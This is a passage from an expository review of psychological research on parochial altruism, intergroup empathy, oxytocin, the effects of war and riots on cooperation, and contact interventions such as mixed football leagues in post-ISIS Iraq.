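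The football fans played the intergroup prisoner's dilemma with ten tokens, worth €1 each. A fan who scored ten points higher on altruism put about 0.8 more tokens into the harmful pool, and one who scored ten points higher on parochialism put in about 0.6 more. Altruism led people to harm the other side because the game offered no other way to help their own.

The Democrats and Republicans could also give to the harmless pool. Ten more points of altruism now added only about 0.2 tokens to the harmful pool but 0.8 to the harmless one. Ten more points of parochialism added about 0.3 tokens to the harmful pool and reduced giving to the harmless one by 0.2. The two scores explained 21% of the variation in harmless giving and about 4% in harmful giving, though the 4% figure also takes account of age and gender. In this game, altruists usually helped insiders without harming outsiders when they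 could.

If Choi and Bowles are right, conflict should raise both altruism and parochialism. Nyangatom men near the violent border were more altruistic than men in the interior, but not more parochial. An earlier count had found nine raids and 15 deaths in 18 months near the border and none in the interior.

In the last study, Böhm and colleagues asked Americans to rate how much conflict they saw between five pairs of groups, including supporters and opponents of abortion rights. Each person then made the choices for the pair they rated highest and the pair they rated lowest. On a scale where higher scores mean fairer treatment of outsiders, the average was 18.5 for the high-conflict pair and 21.2 for the low-conflict pair. Altruism toward insiders was the same for both. The difference in treatment of outsiders is small, at 0.14 standard deviations, but the original model allows no difference.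 Moral disagreement, rather than conflict as such, may be the cause, because it increased hostility in Weisel and Böhm's games and may have been more common in the pairs that people rated highest.

### What money games can show about violence

The games test whether people want to hurt outsiders when they have no other reason to. They are good evidence that most people do not. They are less informative about how many people would take part in real violence.

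The stakes were low. Weisel and Böhm paid six of their 395 football fans, so each fan had about a 1.5% chance of receiving the money, and the €40 they held was worth about 60 cents on average. Players who harm the other team take no physical risk and see no one suffer, which could make harm more common than in real life. But they also lack a raider's rewards and grudges, which could make it less common. Nobody gives players orders, and Böhm and colleagues point out that their games offered the two sides no way to cooperate.

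Because arbitrary groups produce so little spite, Mifune and colleagues argue that real conflicts arise from disputes over resources, moral differences and past fighting rather than from a built-in urge to attack outsiders. Their argument fits their own result and most of Halevy's. It doesn't rule out an inherited readiness for hostility that only real enemies set off, which an experiment on groups labelled with painters' names could not detect.

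Averages are also a poor guide to a danger that comes from a few people. If 6% of a foraging group of 78 were strongly parochial, that would be about five people, enough for an ambush. Loyalty or fear of revenge might then lead other members to join a fight they would never have started.

The closest evidence connecting these measures to actual violence comes from the Nyangatom. Men who scored higher on altruism toward insiders were more likely to have joined a battle or raid in the previous six months, but this link was weaker among men who treated outsiders more fairly. Böhm and colleagues had not planned this analysis, which rests on 111 men. They also can't tell whether generous men who favoured their own people were more willing to fight or whether fighting had changed them.

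## Do empathy and loyalty follow group membership?

People usually feel more for members of their own group than for outsiders, but the gap is often small, and in some experiments it disappears. The gap is clearest between rival groups, where part of it is pleasure at the outsiders' bad luck. Loyalty also follows group membership, and children as young as six punish selfish outsiders more harshly than selfish insiders. The evidence that the hormone oxytocin strengthens this favouritism is much weaker than it looked in 2010.

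### Watching someone else in pain

Much of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which estimates where the brain is more active from changes in blood oxygen. When people watch someone in pain, activity usually rises in the anterior cingulate cortex and the anterior insula. Both regions also respond to a person's own pain, so researchers treat this activity as a sign of empathy.

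Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2009), in *Do You Feel My Pain?*, scanned 17 Chinese and 16 White volunteers while they watched a needle or a cotton swab touch someone's face. The anterior cingulate responded more strongly to the needle when the person was of the volunteer's own race. But Cikara, Bruneau and colleagues (2014), in *Their pain gives us pleasure*, cite another experiment in which White participants responded equally to the suffering of Black and White people. They suggest that perceived competition explains the different results, since White Americans tend to stereotype Asians as more competitive than Black people.

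*Neural responses to ingroup and outgroup members' suffering predict individual differences in costly helping* (Hein, Silani and colleagues, 2010) linked brain activity to helping. Sixteen male football fans watched a fan of their own team or of a rival team suffer pain, and could then reduce the other man's pain by enduring some themselves. Activity in the anterior insula, together with the concern a fan reported, best predicted whether he would help a fellow supporter. A low opinion of the rival and activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region that responds to rewards, best predicted refusal to help him.

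Some fans may have enjoyed the rival's pain, but the accumbens responds to more than pleasure. Sixteen people are also too few to measure the strength of such a link. In a sample of that size, an observed correlation of 0.6 could plausibly reflect a true correlation anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.84.

Saarinen, Jääskeläinen and colleagues (2021), in *Neural basis of in-group bias and prejudices*, combined 87 brain-scan datasets covering 2,328 people and many tasks besides empathy. They found stronger empathic responses to the suffering of insiders than of outsiders. Responses to insiders and outsiders differed in many brain regions when the groups were ethnic, national or political, but only in the cingulate cortex when the groups were arbitrary.

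Sun, Zhou and Jiang (2025), in *The functional brain networks of intergroup empathy bias*, looked only at empathy, covering 19 studies with 583 people in total and 16 to 40 in each sample. The gap in empathy between groups appeared consistently around the left anterior insula and in the medial prefrontal cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain. More than half of the area around the insula lay in the claustrum, a thin sheet of cells beside it. The mental tasks that best matched the network connected to this area included working memory and language, so activity there isn't specific to empathy. *The neural underpinnings of intergroup social cognition* (2021) also found stronger responses to own-race suffering in the medial prefrontal cortex and the insula, but in the right insula rather than the left.

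Five experiments with groups not based on race showed no consistent difference between responses to insiders and outsiders in any brain region. This is weak evidence that no difference exists, because the method needs about 17 to 20 studies to be reliable. The pooled results also can't show how large the gap is, because Sun and colleagues excluded studies that found no significant difference in any region.

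People often rate the pain of in-group and out-group members the same. Čolić (2023), in *Intergroup Empathy*, reviewed the literature and found a bias in every set of brain measurements but not in every set of behavioural ones. Researchers usually attribute this mismatch to participants hiding their racial bias. Čolić tested this explanation on football fans, who have little reason to hide their dislike of a rival club.

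Two of the experiments repeated the usual laboratory tasks on much larger samples, and fans rated the pain of rivals and fellow supporters the same. The other two put the pain in a context, and a bias emerged only when that context concerned the fans' identity as supporters, as with foul play on the pitch. If hidden prejudice explained the mismatch between brain scans and ratings, the ratings given without context should have shown a bias too. The scans may detect something that never affects people's judgements, or researchers may be less likely to publish scans that show no difference.

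### Pleasure at a rival's misfortune

Cikara and colleagues assigned people to new teams with no history and set the teams against each other. Participants then read about good and bad things that had happened to individual members and were unrelated to the contest. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Schadenfreude in Gaza*, they answered separate questions about how bad and how good each event made them feel.

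The two questions can reveal a lack of empathy, or the opposite of empathy: pleasure at someone's misfortune (schadenfreude) or displeasure at someone's good fortune (Glückschmerz). In five experiments, the psychologists varied the relationship between the teams.

| What the experimenters did | What happened |
|---|---|
| Put two teams in direct competition | People felt less empathy for rivals, and more Schadenfreude and Glückschmerz |
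| Added people who belonged to neither team | The gap came mostly from coldness toward rivals, not from unusual warmth toward teammates |
| Told people that the rival team had fallen behind | The gap remained |
| Told people that the rival team had lost | The gap remained |
| Made each team look less like a close-knit unit | The gap narrowed |

The gap survived the rivals' defeat, so an ongoing threat can't be its only cause. Winning may even encourage people to go on competing.

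Someone who reports more pleasure at a rival's illness than at a teammate's may still feel mostly sorry for both, and only a little less sorry for the rival. But real rivalries produce something close to gladness. Fans of the Boston Red Sox and New York Yankees baseball teams reported pleasure when the other team failed to score, even against a third team. Fans whose reward-related brain regions responded more to a rival team's failures were also more willing to harm its fans.

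Empathy shows a similar pattern in politics. *Empathic Conservatives and Moralizing Liberals* (2023) describes an experiment with more than 900 American liberals and conservatives. Participants reported less empathy for someone from the other side than for someone from their own side or someone neutral. Their empathy for someone from their own side did not differ from their empathy for someone neutral.

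Romano and colleagues found the reverse in their money game, where people favoured compatriots but did not penalise foreigners. The results probably differ because most foreigners are not rivals. A rating scale also lets people report pleasure at someone's bad luck, which the money game did not.

### Uneven empathy and the treatment of outsiders

If empathy follows group lines, an empathetic person may not be especially kind to outsiders. Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe (2017), in *Parochial Empathy Predicts Reduced Altruism and the Endorsement of Passive Harm*, tested whether the treatment of outsiders depends less on a person's general empathy than on the gap between their empathy for insiders and for outsiders, which the researchers called parochial empathy. Passive harm means withholding help from outsiders or preventing others from easing their suffering.

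In their first experiment, 84 Americans believed they were joining an English-speaking team in a problem-solving contest against an Arabic-speaking team. They read about 16 events, such as a serious illness, half of which had happened to teammates and half to opponents, and rated how good and how bad each made them feel. After solving some puzzles, they could try up to 20 more, earning 10 cents for the Arab Red Crescent Society with each correct answer. A week later, 68 of them said what share of US visas should go to Arabs. They also divided a bonus between victims of the Boston Marathon bombings and civilian victims of drone strikes in Afghanistan and Yemen.

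On average, participants scored 80.7 for empathy with Americans and 78.3 for empathy with Arabs, a difference of 0.23 standard deviations. Romano and colleagues found a gap in giving of almost the same size. People with larger empathy gaps tended to do less for outsiders on every measure, but the weakest of these correlations was about 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between people.

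Bruneau and colleagues then studied Hungarians' attitudes to refugees and Greeks' attitudes to Germans, and measured people's general concern for others. In all three samples, people who felt more empathy for outsiders treated them better, while those who felt more empathy for insiders treated outsiders worse. Both effects remained after the psychologists controlled for general concern.

That does not show that caring about one's own people makes anyone hostile to outsiders. The averages and spreads in the first experiment imply a correlation of about 0.7 between empathy for Americans and empathy for Arabs, so people who felt more for one group usually felt more for the other. Böhm and colleagues similarly found that people who were kinder to insiders also tended to be fairer to outsiders.

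The harmful effect of in-group empathy appears only when comparing people with the same level of empathy for outsiders. Suppose two people both score 75 for outsiders, but one also scores 75 for insiders and the other 95. The second person empathises more with insiders, and it would not be surprising if she also favoured them when giving money. The result may therefore reflect a general habit of favouring insiders, of which empathy is only one sign.

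Evidence from real conflicts also links violence against outsiders to strong feeling for insiders. Bruneau and colleagues cite interviews with people who had committed or attempted extreme violence against another group. These people felt a great deal of empathy for their own community. Among Israelis and Palestinians, people with more concern for their own community were more willing to endorse harm to the other community. The Nyangatom men who were most generous to their own people were also more likely to have joined raids.

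### Loyalty, fairness and punishment

Loyalty is hardest to tell apart from ordinary kindness when it requires no sacrifice from anyone. Whistleblowing, which means reporting someone's wrongdoing to an outside authority, makes the sacrifice clear because staying loyal to the wrongdoer means letting the wrong go unreported. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The Whistleblower's Dilemma and the Fairness–Loyalty Tradeoff*, argued that people's decisions about whether to report depend on whether they value fairness or loyalty more.

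Psychologists ran five studies. In some, they measured how much people valued fairness compared with loyalty, and those who leaned towards fairness were more willing to report unethical behaviour. To test whether these values caused the difference, the psychologists also led some participants to think about the importance of fairness and others to think about loyalty. The fairness group became more willing to report wrongdoing than the loyalty group.

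Since a short exercise can shift participants in this way, loyalty does not seem to be a fixed rule that protects insiders whatever the consequences. But most of the evidence concerns what people say they would do, and few participants risked a job or a friendship. The comparison also treats the two values as opposites, so someone who cares deeply about both gets the same score as someone who cares about neither, though the first would probably find the decision much harder.

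Attachment to a group can also help outsiders. Bruneau and colleagues describe research in which people who identified more strongly with their country felt more shame or guilt about its treatment of minorities. A loyal citizen may want her country to behave well because its conduct reflects on her. This kind of guilt depends on the wrongdoer's group, unlike the guilt described earlier, which depends on the victim's.

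Jordan, McAuliffe and Warneken (2014) studied children's anger at unfairness, or at least its effects, in *Development of In-Group Favoritism in Children's Third-Party Punishment of Selfishness*. They put six- and eight-year-olds into new groups and showed them how one child had divided something with another. The children could then give up some of their own rewards to punish a selfish child.

Six-year-olds punished more when the selfish child was an outsider, and also when the victim was an insider. Eight-year-olds punished more often than six-year-olds and were still harsher on selfish outsiders, but they were equally willing to punish on behalf of insiders and outsiders. For adults in Papua New Guinea, by contrast, the victim's group made the largest difference. However, the children's groups were new and meant little, while the adults belonged to the Wolimbka and Ngenika, who would have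 to live beside each other after the game.

The experiment supports the idea that children favour their group as soon as they begin to enforce fairness. It can't show that the bias is inborn, since a six-year-old has had years to learn about teams and families. The change between six and eight suggests that children at least partly learn to be impartial, perhaps from adults who insist that rules apply to everyone.

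### Oxytocin

Oxytocin is a hormone involved in birth, breastfeeding and social bonding. De Dreu, Greer and colleagues (2010), in *The Neuropeptide Oxytocin Regulates Parochial Altruism in Intergroup Conflict Among Humans*, proposed that it also helps produce favouritism in conflicts between groups. In their experiments, men took oxytocin or a placebo by nasal spray, without knowing which, and then played economic games in small teams.

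One of these games was the version of the intergroup prisoner's dilemma with both a harmless and a harmful pool. Men who had taken oxytocin put more money into the harmless pool but not the harmful one. In other games, they were less cooperative toward a rival team when it could do their own side serious damage. De Dreu and colleagues concluded that oxytocin promotes trust and cooperation within the group, and defensive but not offensive aggression toward competitors. They called this "tend and defend".

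The title therefore overstates the main result. Oxytocin raised only generosity to insiders, and hostility appeared only when outsiders were a threat. *Oxytocin has 'tend-and-defend' functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates*, a 2022 review that De Dreu co-wrote, argues more narrowly that oxytocin makes people like insiders more without changing how they feel about outsiders. Dutch participants who inhaled it, for example, expressed more liking for other Dutch people. In another study, oxytocin strengthened Chinese men's brain responses to Asian faces in pain but not to White ones.

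Even the narrower claim rests on uncertain methods. *Intranasal Oxytocin: Myths and Delusions* (Leng and Ludwig, 2016) argues that very little oxytocin from a nasal spray reaches the brain, while a large amount enters the blood. Any effect on behaviour could therefore begin elsewhere in the body.

The experiments were also small. Walum, Waldman and Young (2016), in *Statistical and Methodological Considerations for the Interpretation of Intranasal Oxytocin Studies*, estimated that a typical study of healthy people had about 49 participants and was looking for an effect of about 0.28 standard deviations. Such a study has only a 16% chance of detecting that effect. With 49 people split between oxytocin and placebo, a difference is statistically significant only if it is at least about 0.57 standard deviations, so a study that finds a significant effect will report one at least twice as large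 as the real one. Many of the significant results will also be false positives.

Unpublished failures make this worse. Lane, Luminet and colleagues (2016) reviewed all the oxytocin experiments from their own laboratory, including unpublished ones, and found an average effect close to zero.

The best-known claim about oxytocin, that it makes people more willing to trust a stranger with money, also failed a large test. *A registered replication study on oxytocin and trust* (Declerck, Boone and colleagues, 2020) tested 677 people under a plan published in advance and found that oxytocin did not increase trust overall. The experiment did not involve rival groups, so it can't directly refute De Dreu's result, but it tested the same kind of spray on the same kind of choice with a much larger sample.

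More recent work looks for conditions under which oxytocin has an effect. Cherki, Winter and colleagues (2024) report in *Intranasal oxytocin interacts with testosterone reactivity to modulate parochial altruism* that its influence depends on how a person's testosterone responds. This may be correct, but it takes a much larger sample to establish an effect that differs between people than one that everybody shares. The oxytocin findings are therefore poor evidence for an inherited mechanism behind parochial altruism.

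### Built in, chosen or learned?

In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that bias is part of how empathy works. He compares empathy to a spotlight because it focuses on one person at a time, and we feel it more easily for people who are close, attractive or similar to us. He recommends relying instead on compassion, guided by reason, which is concern for people's welfare that doesn't require feeling what they feel.

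*Minding the Gap* (Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe, 2015) found in three experiments that participants felt more empathy for their own team than for a competing one, although the teams were new. Fear from an unrelated source can also increase the bias. In *The Impact of Incidental Fear on Empathy Towards In-Group and Out-Group Pain* (2025), Chinese participants who had just seen frightening pictures of animals felt less empathy for the pain of people of another race. A second experiment found the same for pupils of another school.

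The psychologist Jamil Zaki argues in *Empathy: A Motivated Account* (2014) that empathy is not simply automatic, and that people seek it out when it brings them closer to others and avoid it when it would be painful, expensive or a handicap in a competition. On this view, a football fan who feels nothing for an injured rival is able to empathise but has a motive not to. People can avoid empathy without deciding to, for example by looking away from suffering.

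Cikara and colleagues' results support Zaki's view, because competition increased the bias and nothing competition-related about the sufferers' misfortunes could explain the increase. *Understanding racial bias through electroencephalography* (2023) describes experiments in which brain responses to pain in other-race faces grew when participants concentrated on what the person was feeling, or when that person joined their team.

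A stronger test would be to change the motive itself and see whether the gap closes. *Using performance art to promote intergroup prosociality by cultivating the belief that empathy is unlimited* (2022) reports one attempt. Among people who received no message, 84% hugged an insider and 70% hugged an outsider, while nearly all the others shook hands. Among those encouraged to think of empathy as unlimited, 86% hugged an insider and 86% hugged an outsider. But according to *Brief empathy interventions online can decrease but not increase empathic tendencies* (2025), short messages of this kind can lower empathy more easily than they raise it. People may have less control over their empathy than Zaki's account suggests, or a brief message may not be enough to change their motives.

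Familiarity is a simpler explanation for the empathy gap. People see more faces of their own race and may read them better. The review of brain recordings reports an experiment in which people recognised pain from fewer painful details when the face was of their own race. If people feel less empathy for other races because they notice less of their pain, the gap could exist without any preference for their own group.

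Familiarity can't explain a gap between new teams whose members look alike, though. It also doesn't easily explain the study described in PsyPost's *brain imaging study suggests that interactions with other cultures can reverse racial ingroup biases in empathy*. Students who had spent 6 to 36 weeks in China responded more strongly to pain in Asian faces than in White ones, whereas others showed the usual preference for their own race. A few months could not have made Asian faces more familiar to them than the faces they had grown up with. Living in China may have changed which people mattered to the students, although those who chose to study there may already have differed from the rest.

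Similarity does not explain the political gap well either. *Empathic Conservatives and Moralizing Liberals* considers similarity, liking and moral judgement as possible causes and attributes the gap to moral judgement. People felt less empathy for opponents they saw as immoral, which fits the greater hostility German students showed toward supporters of the far-right NPD.

No single explanation covers all the findings. Shen, Hu and colleagues, in *Racial bias in neural response for pain is modulated by minimal group*, found that responses to pain in the brain's right insula varied with an arbitrary group label, while responses in the anterior cingulate varied with race. Familiarity may affect how quickly people recognise pain, and rivalry may affect how much they care about it. The quick reversals count against a fixed preference for one's own race. They are compatible with an inherited tendency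 to feel more for whoever currently counts as an insider, and Bloom's argument needs no more than that.

### How a bounded emotion can bind people together

An emotion that people feel only toward their own group can still benefit them. The economist Robert Frank, in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), explained emotions such as guilt and loyalty as commitments, which make a person keep promises he would gain by breaking. Suppose two hunters can each bring home 10 units of meat by working together, but either could secretly take 15. A hunter who cares only about meat would cheat, and a partner who knows this will refuse to hunt with him. If guilt makes cheating feel like a loss of 6 units, the theft is worth only 9 to him, so he stays honest and gets a partner. The partner must be able to recognise this guilt, which is why Frank emphasised signs that are hard to fake, such as blushing, and a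 reputation built over years. Members of the same group have the most chances to observe these signs and the most future hunts to share. If the same man would feel a loss of only 2 units after cheating an outsider, cheating the outsider is worth 13 to him, and outsiders are right not to trust him. His guilt still makes him a reliable partner within his group, and he gains little from feeling it toward people who would never know.

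## What makes people include outsiders, or exclude them?

People who feel threatened by another group help it less. Being on the same team or facing the same danger can lead rivals to treat each other as insiders. There is much less evidence that anything makes people kinder to outsiders in general.

Someone can come to treat an outsider better either by counting them as an insider or by narrowing the gap between how they treat insiders and outsiders. In the formula that Böhm and colleagues use, the first change moves the outsider's payoff from x_out to x_in, and the second brings g closer to a. The two changes look the same if we observe only that outsider, but the first alone doesn't help anyone who is still outside the group.

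### After a war

If conflict produces parochial altruism, people who have suffered in a war should be kinder to insiders and harsher to outsiders than people who have not. In *Can War Foster Cooperation?*, Bauer, Blattman and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the data from 16 studies that compared people who had experienced more violence with people who had experienced less. Most of the studies covered a single country, such as Uganda, Burundi or Nepal.

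In experimental games, people exposed to violence were more generous and cooperative toward insiders, by about 0.25 standard deviations. The difference toward outsiders was 0.04, which could easily be due to chance. War seems to have widened the gap between how people treat insiders and outsiders without making them treat outsiders worse, but only four estimates covered outsiders, compared with twelve for insiders. The Nyangatom near the violent border were more altruistic but not more parochial.

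The richest evidence on the effects of war comes from Sierra Leone. Its civil war, from 1991 to 2002, killed more than 50,000 civilians, and 44% of people in one large survey had lost a member of their household. Eight years after the war, researchers asked people to divide rewards between themselves and an anonymous partner. Direct victims of violence were 23 percentage points less selfish than others when the partner came from their own village, but no less selfish when the partner came from a distant village. The rebels and the army both recruited from many ethnic groups, and the distant villagers were strangers rather than enemies, so the experiment can't show how victims would treat the people who had attacked them.

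Another study from Sierra Leone comes closer to finding hostility. Young street footballers who had seen more violence shared more with their teammates but not with their opponents, and referees showed them more yellow and red cards. The cards may reflect aggression toward the other team, or just rougher play.

Much depends on where the line between in-group and out-group runs. The village was a sensible in-group in Sierra Leone, but in parts of Tajikistan it included the enemy, because neighbours often fought each other in the civil war of 1992 to 1997. Thirteen years after that war ended, people who had experienced violence were less trusting of an anonymous person from their own village than people who had not, especially in regions where the opposing sides lived side by side. But they took part in more local groups, where they could choose their company.

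As with the Nyangatom, these comparisons may mislead. Cooperative people may be more likely to join a village defence force and get hurt, and the least cooperative may move away and never return. Researchers have tried to address this by comparing neighbours, accounting for pre-war wealth, and studying people too young to have been targets. The results hold up fairly well, but Bauer and colleagues concede that none of these methods fully removes the problem.

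They also found that victims of ordinary crime became at least as cooperative as victims of war, which is hard to explain by fighting between groups. People who have lost their savings may need their neighbours more, and some survivors of trauma say they value their relationships more afterwards. If war instead made people follow their group's norms more closely, as one version of the evolutionary theory predicts, victims should also attend more religious rituals and be harsher on people who break the rules. The games measured only a small part of this behaviour.

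### Belfast before, during and after the riots

The anthropologists Antonio Silva and Ruth Mace objected that such studies do not measure how people treat the group they are actually in conflict with. They measured this in Belfast, where most Catholics and Protestants live in separate neighbourhoods and 94% of children attend separate schools. Their team surveyed 940 people at home and paid them £5 each (Silva and Mace 2014, *Cooperation and conflict*). About half then had the chance to give some or all of the money to a local Catholic school, a local Protestant school or the charity Save the Children. Each person heard about only one of the three and did not know the request was part of an experiment. The team also dropped more than 800 stamped letters on the pavement, addressed to invented charities called CatholicAID, ProtestantAID and CancerAID.

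| Recipient | People who gave money | Letters that arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral charity | 76.6% | 65.3% |
| Own side | 76.1% | 62.5% |
| Other side | 51.5% | 53.3% |

People helped their own side about as often as a neutral charity, so the bias lay in helping the other side less.

Silva and Mace also scored how much sectarian violence each person had experienced and how threatened they felt by the other group. Someone with the lowest score had a 64% chance of giving to the other side's school, and someone with the highest score had a 20% chance. In neighbourhoods where people felt little threat, about 70% of letters to the other side's charity arrived, compared with about 30% where they felt the most. The theory predicts that threat reduces help for outsiders and increases help for insiders, but threat made no detectable difference to what people gave their own side.

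Money and education explained more of the overall differences in giving than threat did. Richer people gave more to their own side's school but not noticeably more to the other side's. People with more education were more likely to give to the other side and to Save the Children.

Comparing people at one moment can't show that threat causes anything, since people who already dislike the other side may be quicker to feel threatened. Riots in Belfast gave Silva and Mace a better test. On 3 December 2012, Belfast City Council voted to fly the Union flag on only 18 days a year instead of every day. The protests that followed turned into months of violence that injured 157 police officers. In *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation* (2015), Silva and Mace repeated the donation experiment in two neighbourhoods where they had run it the previous May, once in January 2013 during the riots and again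 in May and June.

People gave about £1 less of their £5 during the riots than before. Gifts to their own side's school fell the most, by £1.23, and later recovered by about £1.04. Gifts to the other side and to the charity also fell. The theory predicts nearly the opposite, that the riots would raise giving to people's own side.

The evidence is thin, though. Silva and Mace ran only 49 donation experiments before the riots, 77 during them and 102 afterwards, and divided each set among three recipients. Gifts to insiders could plausibly have changed by anything from a fall of £2.58 to a rise of 11 pence. Different people answered the door each time, and when the team kept count, only 8% of attempts led to a completed questionnaire. Fear may also have made people less willing to give money to a stranger on the doorstep, whatever it was for. Silva and Mace suggest that people had no reason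 to pull together by giving to a primary school, because that wouldn't help their side win a dispute over a flag.

The Belfast results don't directly contradict the review of wars. Bauer and colleagues compared victims with people who had suffered less, usually years later, so they couldn't tell whether a whole society had become more or less generous. A riot could make everyone less generous while its victims still gave more than their neighbours. But the first Belfast study did compare individuals, and the people who had suffered most were no more generous to their own side than those who had suffered less.

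A few months of riots also do not test Choi and Bowles's simulation, because the people in it never change during their lives. The results do count against a common extension of the theory, in which everyone inherits a readiness for parochial altruism that conflict activates.

### New teams, old categories

Conflict in Belfast changed how people treated outsiders, but Catholics and Protestants stayed on the same sides. Other experiments changed the sides. In *Can race be erased?*, Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides (2001) argued that nothing in the human mind evolved to notice race, because foragers travelled on foot and would almost never have met anyone from a distant population. Knowing who sided with whom would have helped them a great deal. On this view, people notice race only because it helps them guess who someone's allies are in a divided society, so they should notice it less if it stops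 being a good guide.

Psychologists use a surprise memory test to measure how people sort others into groups. In one experiment, participants saw photographs of eight young men, each paired with sentences from a quarrel between two basketball teams, and then had to recall who had said what. Someone who sorts people by race will mix up two Black men, or two White men, more often than a Black man and a White man. Each team had two Black and two White players, so participants could not tell a man's team from his race.

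When all the men wore the same colour, participants sorted them mainly by race. The effect size was 0.67 for race and 0.31 for team, where 0 means no sorting. When the teams wore different colours, participants sorted the men mainly by team (0.79, against 0.49 for race), even though the quarrel lasted less than four minutes.

Voorspoels, Bartlema and Vanpaemel (2014), in *Can race really be erased?*, repeated the experiment with 463 people under a plan registered in advance. They confirmed that team colours reduced sorting by race, but the reduction was half as large as in the first pair of experiments and about a third as large as in the original researchers' replication.

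Pietraszewski (2021), in *The correct way to test the hypothesis*, pointed out a deeper problem that had gone unnoticed for almost twenty years. The teams were racially mixed in both versions of the experiment, and participants could always work out from the quarrel who was on which side. Only the shirts differed. To find out whether mixed teams weaken attention to race, researchers also need a version with no teams. Pietraszewski ran one with 396 students, using the same faces and shirts, and did the same with teams of men and women.

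| What participants saw | Sorting by race | Sorting by sex |
|---|---|---|
| No teams | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Two football teams | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Two basketball teams | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Two basketball teams, with shirts still visible in the memory test | −0.07 | 0.62 |

Teams reduced sorting by race much more than sorting by sex, as the hypothesis predicts. The last row probably exaggerates the effect, because participants could match sentences to shirts without remembering the men. The other rows still show a clear reduction, and the original hypothesis passed a test that its best-known evidence had not provided.

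Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby (2014), in *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin*, found that people also categorised others less by race when they saw mixed groups cooperating peacefully, so the teams do not have to be enemies. Pietraszewski, Curry and colleagues (2015), in *Constituents of political cognition*, found the same effect when people of different races supported the same political party and people of the same race supported different ones.

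These tests measure how people sort strangers in memory, not how they treat them. For *Identity and Emergency Intervention* (2005), Levine, Prosser and colleagues arranged for football fans to come across an injured stranger, and varied his shirt. Fans helped him more often when he wore their own team's shirt than when he wore a rival's shirt or a plain one. In a second experiment, the researchers first led fans to think of themselves as football fans in general. This made the fans more likely to help a rival supporter, but not a man whose shirt gave no sign that he followed football.

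The fans' treatment of the man in the plain shirt is the best evidence that they had widened their in-group but still favoured it over outsiders. If thinking about their wider identity had made them kinder in general, he should have benefited too. The experiments were small, with a few dozen fans in each, but none of the money games described so far distinguishes between these two explanations as clearly.

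Shared danger can lead people to include outsiders without prompting from psychologists. Interviews with survivors, summarised in the University of Sussex's *Effects of social identity on responses to mass emergency evacuation*, suggest that football crowds caught in a disaster came to feel united with everyone in danger, not just supporters of their own team. Some people took risks to help strangers. In Belfast, Catholics and Protestants were in danger from each other, so the danger gave them no such reason to unite.

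Bu (2026) notes that a common identity across groups reduces prejudice but may also make members of minorities less willing to support political change, perhaps because inequality between the groups becomes harder to see. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024) reviewed this research in *The Psychological Effects and Influencing Factors Of Common Ingroup Identity*, found contradictory results, and called for repeated tests.

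### Football teams in Iraq

The psychologist Gordon Allport set out the contact hypothesis in 1954. It holds that people become less prejudiced when they meet members of another group as equals, work with them toward a common goal and have the support of the authorities. The political scientist Salma Mousa tested it under unusually hard conditions. In 2014 the Islamic State of Iraq and Syria (ISIS) drove about 100,000 Christians from their homes, and many of them believed that their Muslim neighbours had helped.

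In *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, Mousa (2020) recruited 42 amateur Christian teams for two-month leagues and gave each team three more players. Mousa randomly assigned each team either Christian or Muslim newcomers. All the Muslim players had also fled ISIS, and local Christian leaders supported the leagues.

| Outcome for Christians with Muslim teammates, compared with those without | Difference |
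|---|---|
| Willing to join a mixed team next season | +13 points |
| Voted for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize | +26 points |
| Trained with Muslims every week, six months later | +49 points |
| Went to a mixed dinner and dance | None detected |
| Used a restaurant voucher in mostly Muslim Mosul | None detected |
| Gave their $1 survey payment to a neutral charity instead of a Christian one | None detected |

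The players were also no more comfortable having Muslim neighbours and blamed Muslims no less for Christians' suffering. They did agree more strongly that Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions were arbitrary, which is easier to believe than that a particular neighbour is safe.

The sportsmanship vote is stronger evidence of wider goodwill than the training figure. Christians in the mixed teams already had Muslims to train with, whereas the prize went to someone they had played against. Their goodwill had therefore spread from their own teammates to other Muslims in the league, but not to Muslims outside it. Mousa suggests that outings were harder to change because they were more demanding, since Mosul was a 40-minute drive away and the trip might have been frightening. That can't explain the donation result, because donating cost the player the same dollar whichever charity he chose.

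Players on mixed teams that reached the final did become friendlier toward Muslim strangers. Mousa had not planned this comparison, and good players may differ from others in other ways. Still, the result fits the idea that contact after a war has to go very well before it changes how people treat members of the other group they haven't met.

Other experiments have also had limited results. Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren (2018) put young Christian and Muslim men in Kaduna, Nigeria, into computer classes that were either mixed or all of one religion. The mixed classes hardly changed prejudice, though men in them discriminated less in money games than men in the single-religion classes. Matt Lowe (2021) assigned Indian men to cricket teams and found that playing alongside men of other castes led to more friendships across castes, while playing against them generally had the opposite effect.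 Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green reviewed the randomised trials in 2019 and found weaker effects on ethnic and racial prejudice than on prejudice toward other groups, such as people with disabilities.

### How far can moral concern reach?

All these experiments widen the in-group only a little, from one team to a league or from one club to all football fans. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that it can widen much further. He accepted that altruism began as an evolved tendency to help relatives, people who return favours and members of one's group. But people also have to justify their conduct to one another, and "it benefits me" convinces nobody else, so they need reasons that count everyone's interests in the same way. Once they reason like that within their group, they can't justify counting the interests of people outside it for less.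 The same applies to the interests of any animal that can suffer.

Singer's argument explains why people ought to extend moral concern to outsiders better than it explains when they do, because a person can accept every step of the argument and still give nothing to a stranger.

Psychologists have tried to measure how widely people extend moral concern. Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016) developed a scale on which people place 30 items, including relatives, foreigners, criminals, chimpanzees, fish and trees, in an inner circle of concern, an outer circle, the fringes or outside altogether. Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019) found that American liberals expressed more concern than conservatives for the world relative to the nation, and for nonhumans relative to people. These surveys show that people differ widely, in ways related to their other values. But people can put a fish in the inner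 circle without giving anything up for it, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would sacrifice.

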